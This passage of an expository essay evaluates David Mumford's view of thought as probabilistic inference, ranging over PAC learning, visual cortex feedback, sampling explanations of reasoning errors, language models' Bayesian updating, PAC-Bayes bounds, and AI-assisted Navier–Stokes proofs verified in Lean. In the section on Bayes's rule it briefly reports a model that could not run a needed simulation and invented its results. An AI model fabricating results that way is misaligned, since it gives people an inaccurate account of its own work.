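In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued for a sharper result, that inference can be fast only in networks that are close to being trees. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. On 28 October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had proved the hypothesis false, so the 2010 result can no longer rest on it. According to Aaronson (2026), the new 3-SAT algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables. For a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the algorithm is no practical help to a brain.

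A brain only has to solve the networks it meets, not every possible network. This is a fair reply to theorems about the worst case, but Mumford's hypothesis is incomplete until someone can say which networks brains use and why these are easy to solve.

### Learning from examples

Mumford thinks that Leslie Valiant's PAC model, short for "probably approximately correct", is by far the most convincing definition of inductive learning. One of a class C of yes-or-no rules is true, and a learner has to guess it from n examples with correct answers. The class is PAC-learnable if there is a learner such that, for all ε₁ and ε₂ above 0, some n works for every rule in C and every probability distribution over the cases:

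Prob(the guess is wrong on less than a fraction ε₂ of cases) > 1 − ε₁

The same n must work for every distribution, so the learner does not need to know in advance which cases are common. But the definition assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and the learner picks any rule that fits all the examples. A rule that is wrong on at least 5% of cases fits n independent examples with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which is less than e^(−0.05n). The chance that at least one such rule fits all n examples is therefore less than 1,000e^(−0.05n). This is below 5% once n exceeds 20 × ln 20,000, or about 198.1, so 199 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the chosen rule is wrong on less than 5% of cases. For a million rules, 337 examples are enough.

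A learner still needs a restricted class of rules. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible yes-or-no rules about 100 yes-or-no variables, and if the class includes them all, the same formula gives about 1.8 × 10³¹ examples. Mumford's version of the definition also sets no limit on the time it takes to find a rule that fits. It covers only yes-or-no rules, while his hypothesis requires that brains learn the numbers in a Gibbs model with dynamic links. He reports progress on this but no proof.

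### A learning problem that ZFC cannot settle

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of cases on which those rules produce every possible pattern of answers. A class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learning theorists wanted a similar measure for other kinds of learning. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues showed in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; journal version 2019) that no such measure exists for one natural generalisation of PAC learning.

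In their problem, a learner sees points between 0 and 1 drawn at random from an unknown distribution whose probability all lies on a countable set. The learner must name a finite set of points whose total probability is close to the highest possible. They turn this into a game in which Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob a few of them, and Bob must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send the largest and Bob can name every number up to it.

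For real numbers, two points are enough if the continuum hypothesis is true. The well-ordering from Freiling's dart argument then puts only countably many points before any given point. Alice sends x, the last of her points in this order. She and Bob have already agreed on a list of the points before each possible x, so she also sends whichever of her other points comes latest on the list for x. Bob names x and every point on that list up to and including the second point she sent. In general, the learning problem has a solution if and only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers. ZFC cannot settle whether there are finitely many.

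So what is learnable in this problem depends on a close relative of the continuum hypothesis, which Mumford dismissed as meaningless. The connection with real learning is remote, though. Ben-David, Hrubeš and their co-authors concede that the case may not arise in practice, and they count any mathematical function as a learner, whether or not a computer could run it. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that the problem isn't undecidable, because no algorithm solves it. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) notes that PAC learnability, Valiant's own definition, does not, loosely speaking, vary from one model of set theory to another.

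Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found a learning problem in which it matters whether the learner can choose at random. The learner sees only positive examples and must answer with a rule from a given class. Each rule accepts either a single point or a very large set A plus one extra point, called a marker. After seeing several points of A, the learner must include a marker with no evidence about which is right. A learner that picks at random from 100 markers includes any particular wrong one only 1% of the time. A learner without random choice must make its marker depend on the sample, and for a suitable A, ZFC cannot settle whether any way of doing so works. The result fits Mumford's picture of thought as ending in a random draw, but A is uncountable, and for countable domains ZFC does give an exact test of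 learnability.

### Feedback in the visual cortex

Around 1990, Mumford proposed that Bayes's rule explains why the cortex has so many backward connections, from higher areas to those nearer the senses. In the simplest version, which Mumford recalls in his 2020 commentary, a higher area sends down the prior probabilities of the things that might be in view. The lower area combines them with how well each possibility accounts for the signal from the eye.

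*Hierarchical Bayesian inference in the visual cortex* (Lee and Mumford, 2003) developed the idea using recordings from awake monkeys. In 2001, Lee and Nguyen had recorded from the early visual areas V1 and V2 while monkeys looked at a Kanizsa figure, in which notched discs create the appearance of a square whose edges are mostly missing. Neurons in V2 responded to the missing edges after about 65 milliseconds, and neurons in V1 after about 100, although signals from the eye reach V1 first. The natural explanation is that higher areas inferred a square and sent the result back down. The traditional view, by contrast, treats V1 and V2 as filters that extract local features and pass them upwards. Lee and Mumford suggested particle filtering as one model of the exchange between higher and lower areas.

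The delay is good evidence of feedback but much weaker evidence that the brain uses Bayes's rule. A brain that filled in familiar shapes without representing probabilities could produce the same delay.

### Errors and samples

People, including doctors, make large and systematic mistakes with explicit probabilities. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people there would be about 50 false positives and at most one true positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

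Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a mistake that is harder to excuse. In 1983 they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

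Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater replied in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) that a mind can be Bayesian without calculating any probabilities. It could draw a few samples from its model of the world and judge by those. In 2020, with Jian-Qiao Zhu, they added that people correct for small samples by moving their estimates towards 50%, and may draw fewer samples for a compound statement. Suppose the correction adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the samples. If "bank teller" has a true probability of 5% and someone draws ten samples, the average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/12, or 12.5%. If "feminist bank teller" has a true probability of 4% and the same person draws only four samples, the average is (0.16 + 1)/6, or about 19%, so the less probable statement gets the higher estimate.

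This explains the error, but a theory that can adjust the number of samples for each question can explain many errors. A better test is whether people's estimates vary as samples would. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after the three-week delay. If people were recalling a single stored estimate, a second guess would add nothing. The result fits sampling well, although other kinds of random noise in memory could have the same effect.

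Sampling is less accurate than choosing the most probable answer, a drawback Mumford does not discuss. If a doctor's posterior gives one condition 70% and another 30%, always naming the first is right 70% of the time. Drawing one condition at random from the posterior is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Taking the most common result of three draws is right about 61% of the time. Mumford defines thinking as drawing a sample, yet the methods he describes for doing so mostly look for the most probable answer. Sampling makes more sense as an easier substitute for a calculation that a brain cannot do than as the purpose of thought.

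### Causes

Pearl, whose burglar alarm story gave Mumford his main example, came to think probability was not enough. Pearl wrote in *Causality*, published in 2000, the same year as Mumford's essay, that he now regarded causal relations as fundamental and probabilities as surface phenomena.

The alarm example shows why. With the figures used earlier, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.94%. If Holmes sets it off himself with the test button, the probability stays at 0.01%. Pearl writes the first probability as P(B | A) and the second as P(B | do(A)). A network with an arrow from burglary to alarm and one with the arrow reversed can have the same joint probabilities for burglaries and alarms, but they give different values for P(B | do(A)). Holmes could not find out which network is right just by watching burglaries and alarms, however long he watched.

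Mumford says that the arrows in Holmes's network represent causes, but he states his hypothesis only in terms of probability models and Bayesian inference. Pearl's remedy keeps most of that hypothesis. To work out the effect of pressing the button, Holmes deletes the arrows that lead into the alarm, sets the alarm to "on", and applies Bayes's rule to the remaining network.

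## How the predictions compare with AI and mathematics since 2000

At the end of his essay, Mumford predicted that "stochastic methods will transform pure and applied mathematics" early in the new millennium, and that people will come to see statistics as "the standard way in which we reason and think". He was more careful about artificial intelligence, writing, "I refrain from making any claims now". He thought stochastic methods had a better chance than logic of duplicating human abilities on a computer, but said this was not yet clear.

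The philosopher David Corfield wrote in a 2006 blog post, *David Mumford*, that he found it hard to name any area of AI except automated theorem proving where statistics was not beating logic. He suspected that even there nobody had tried hard enough to use statistics. After an email from a reader, Denis Lomas, he added a caution, which also applies to all AI since then, that statistical tools may work well and still provide little evidence about how humans think. Corfield noted that one could model parts of vision with the mathematics of dynamical systems without anyone concluding that thought is a dynamical system.

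### A novel as a random sample

Mumford lists a novel among his examples of random variables, describing it as a random sample from its author's posterior distribution on stories, given everything the author has learned about the world. He promised to develop this idea in his last section but did not. Language models now routinely do something similar when they generate stories by sampling from a probability distribution learned from text.

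A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score zᵢ for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws a token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new scores. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. So a program that draws one token at a time is also drawing a whole story from a probability distribution on stories.

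A language model avoids the main difficulty with Gibbs models, which is computing the constant Z. For texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, Z would be a sum of 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. A language model needs only 100 sums of 100,000 terms each.

A language model resembles Mumford's novelist except in its model of the world. Engineers train it to predict text without giving it an explicit account of how the world works. Whatever information it has about the world is implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers usually train it further to produce answers that people like or that solve problems, so its probabilities no longer simply estimate how a text would continue.

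In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took a football article on the day it appeared and replaced most of its content words with nonsense words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers and grammar were enough for it to identify the sport, but it got the teams wrong.

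### Networks instead of hand-built models

Mumford expected researchers to design the structure of their probability models by hand, for example with dynamic links. He mentions neural networks only in passing and lists gradient descent among the methods that get stuck. But the major advances in AI since 2000 came from large neural networks with little built-in structure, trained by gradient descent on huge amounts of data.

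In his 2020 commentary, Mumford describes a basic network as layers of units. Each unit computes

max(0, M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the outputs of the layer below and the M's and b are weights. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Mumford calls it a "miracle" that this works so well, since even a network with a truly huge number of weights usually does almost as well on new data as on the data it learned from. In lectures he trains a network with 12 weights to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and learned in essentially the same way.

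In the essay, gradient descent has to find the best explanation of each new scene, whereas deep learning uses it beforehand, in training, to set the weights. Training still relies on probability, since a language model is trained by raising the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Mumford was therefore right that probability would be central, but he did not foresee how little of the model people would have to design.

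A 2019 experiment by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning changed Mumford's mind about grammar. They studied BERT, a Google network trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. BERT represents each word in a sentence by a long list of numbers. Hewitt and Manning looked for a way to reduce these lists to a few dimensions so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of its grammar. In "The dog near the trees barks", for example, "barks" links directly to "dog" but indirectly to "trees", the word next to it. According to Mumford, about 20 dimensions were enough to predict the correct tree with 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained BERT on grammar.

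Mumford and Song-Chun Zhu had argued that all thinking needs something like parse trees. Mumford later thought the trees might be only implicit. The experiment supports this later view less strongly than he suggests, because it shows that the grammar can be recovered from BERT's numbers but doesn't show that BERT uses it to fill in words.

### Bayes's rule and invented answers

A language model can assign probabilities without updating them as Bayes's rule requires. For example, "She likes social satire, and her favourite author is Jane Austen" describes the same person when its halves are reversed, but a model may not give the two versions matching probabilities.

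In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured how far language models depart from Bayes's rule. They took pairs of names, such as Shakespeare and Austen, and computed the ratio of the probabilities a model gave a piece of evidence after each name. By Bayes's rule, reading the evidence first should multiply the odds between the two names by this ratio. Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the required and actual changes, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion weights, but every model changed its odds too little. At the Qwen model's rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by only about 3.

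Language models also often change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order. With exact Bayesian inference, the predictions would stay the same if the order carried no information. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, treat this as a measurable loss of accuracy, not a refutation of the Bayesian account. In their tests, the predictions were still closer to Bayesian ones than to those of a standard non-Bayesian method. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models update in a roughly Bayesian way, but do so less well as an interaction goes on.

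Models do much better when they can reason in writing before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior, all the other probabilities and the experimental results, and asked for the posterior. Without written reasoning, every model ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With it, recent models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

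This is weaker support for Mumford's hypothesis than it may seem, because the successful models wrote down Bayes's rule and calculated with it. Their immediate judgements, which are closer to what he means by thinking, were poor.

Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version in which no formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly saw that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one, so it made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a real simulation and nearly matched the ideal Bayesian.

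Mumford had discussed such inventions, or "hallucinations", in a talk in Beijing in July 2023. In *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA*, the paper based on the talk, he argues that they arise because GPT has no senses or limbs, so it makes no difference to GPT whether Santa Claus exists. He hoped for models that learn cause and effect through robots or virtual worlds, and that use the internet to tell truth from fiction. After the talk he found that Google was already connecting language models to vision and simple robot movements. Models with access to the internet and to code are now common, and code stopped the inventions in the protein test. A body has turned out to be less necessary than he expected, at least in mathematics, where models without one have since solved famous problems.

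### How far learning theory explains the miracle

The success of large networks is also hard to explain with PAC learning, Mumford's preferred definition of learning from examples. The formula that gave 199 examples for choosing among 1,000 rules gives about 222 million for a network with a million 16-bit weights, which can represent up to 2^16,000,000 rules. Yet larger networks learn to classify photographs from the roughly 1.2 million examples in ImageNet, a standard collection.

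One remedy, described in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), is to give each rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data, and to use ln(1/P(h)) in place of the logarithm of the number of rules. If simple rules get higher priors and the trained network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the number of examples falls to about 139,000, however many weights the network has. PAC-Bayes theory extends this approach to probability distributions over rules, and so combines two ideas that Mumford admired.

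*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how such guarantees have been extended to larger models. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a meaningful one for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. By 2024 researchers had obtained guarantees for language models as large as LLaMA 2, though these relied on techniques such as storing the weights less precisely.

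Mumford's miracle now has a partial explanation, but a correct guarantee may still not explain much. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that these bounds often fail to show why large networks do well on new data. If a bound is good because the prior already favours good networks, we still need to explain why that prior suits the world. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring a model's complexity by the features it actually uses instead of by its weights. But it exaggerates the puzzle by saying that language models have far more weights than training tokens. The proportions in Mumford's Beijing talk, trillions of words and billions of weights, are more realistic.

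### Differential equations with noise

Mumford thought the case for stochastic methods in mathematics was perhaps most convincing for differential equations. Every such equation leaves something out. Newton's laws predict the motion of the planets well for perhaps 100 million years, but over a billion years the omitted effects add up and make the prediction useless. Mumford therefore claimed that all differential equations model the world better with a random term, and that the classical analysis of an equation is useful only if it is stable when such a term is added.

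Even very small noise can matter in the long run. The equation dx/dt = x describes something like a ball balanced on top of a hill. Without noise, x stays at 0 if it starts there. Random kicks of size ε push it left or right with equal probability, and its distance from 0 then grows roughly like εeᵗ, so a smaller ε only delays its departure.

Mumford's best example is the Burgers equation, which describes a simplified fluid moving along a line. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it and forms a shock, a sudden jump in speed. Without noise, there can be many shocks. Weinan E, Yakov Sinai and others studied the equation on a loop with a random force. They found that, with probability 1, exactly one shock lasts for all time, past and future, and absorbs all the others. The noise simplifies the long-term behaviour but does not remove shocks.

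### Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations

Mumford's "grand challenge" was to analyse the stochastic Navier–Stokes equations, which might lead to an understanding of turbulence. Without noise, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity of the fluid, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid whose density never changes. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could blow up, which means reaching unlimited speeds in a finite time.

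OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth outside force can blow up. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) announced that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had made heavy use of AI to prove blow-up with no outside force.

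Both proofs concern the deterministic equations, so neither meets Mumford's challenge. They do support his view that exact equations are only partial models. As OpenAI points out, no real fluid moves infinitely fast, so blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid.

Whether noise prevents blow-up depends on the kind of noise. A random push that is the same everywhere doesn't prevent it, because the push only moves the whole fluid about, and someone moving with the fluid would see the same blow-up. Noise that varies from place to place can make blow-up unlikely. In *On the absence of blow-up in the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Agresti (2026) adds a fine-grained random motion that carries the fluid along. This motion leaves the energy balance unchanged but mixes the fluid so well that it acts like extra viscosity. For any limit on the size of the starting flow and any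 ε above 0, Agresti finds a noise of this kind under which every sufficiently regular starting flow within the limit stays smooth forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

Noise that grows with the velocity can help in another way. Suppose a quantity repeatedly goes up or down by 50% with equal probability. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value, and ten of each leave it at about 6%. Most paths therefore shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant. Brandt and Kukavica (2026), in *Regularizing the Navier-Stokes Equations by One Noise Component*, use this effect with noise that acts only through the vertical velocity. They show that, for a suitable nonlinear noise, the probability that the flow stays smooth approaches 1 as the noise gets stronger, but not that it equals 1 for any fixed strength.

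Results for simpler equations give reason for caution, since noise does not always prevent blow-up in them. *Global Existence and Stability of 3D Stochastic NSEs* (2026) cites a one-dimensional model in which fast-growing noise prevents blow-up, but blow-up still has a positive probability under linear noise. *Pseudo-differential noise and nonlocal singularity formation in the stochastic Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation* (2026) shows that singularities can still form in another one-dimensional model under noise that carries the solution along. For Navier–Stokes, Agresti and Brandt and Kukavica choose their noise for its effect, and neither result settles whether blow-up survives weak noise of the kind found in a real fluid. The relevance of the deterministic proofs is therefore still open by Mumford's test of stability. His challenge also remains open, since a proof that a flow stays smooth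 does not describe its turbulence.

### Proofs found by sampling and checked by logic

Statistically trained systems have now also succeeded at theorem proving, Corfield's one exception in 2006. OpenAI had groups of agents work on the Navier–Stokes question, some trying to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can blow up. The agents were copies of a language model that could run code and exchange messages. A group of about 10,000 agents found the blow-up proof some 88 hours after the project began. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

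Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language with a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The checker always gives the same result for a given proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in Buckmaster and Alpöge's project.

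The checker addresses the problem Mumford illustrated with Tolstoi and the half-wit. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 0.999 probability of being right, the probability that the whole proof is right is only about 0.37, so a plausible argument of that length is weak evidence. Once Lean has checked every step, the length no longer matters. The remaining doubts are whether the checker itself is correct and whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

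Guessing is just as necessary. Lean can check a proof, but it cannot choose which of countless possible arguments to try. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain step on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance, provided that something can recognise the right one. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof similarly divides the work between guessing and checking. Tao describes its strategy as first constructing an approximate solution numerically, then proving rigorously that an exact one exists.

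This is good evidence for Mumford's view of how to search for mathematics, but poor evidence for his description of logic as an idealization, because here logic is a working tool that decides whether the search has succeeded. Lean's users do not accept plausibility as proof, just as Plato's Socrates did not accept it in geometry.

However, Lean cannot make a proof understandable. Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists only in Lean, and mathematicians were still trying to work out its strategy when Tao announced it.
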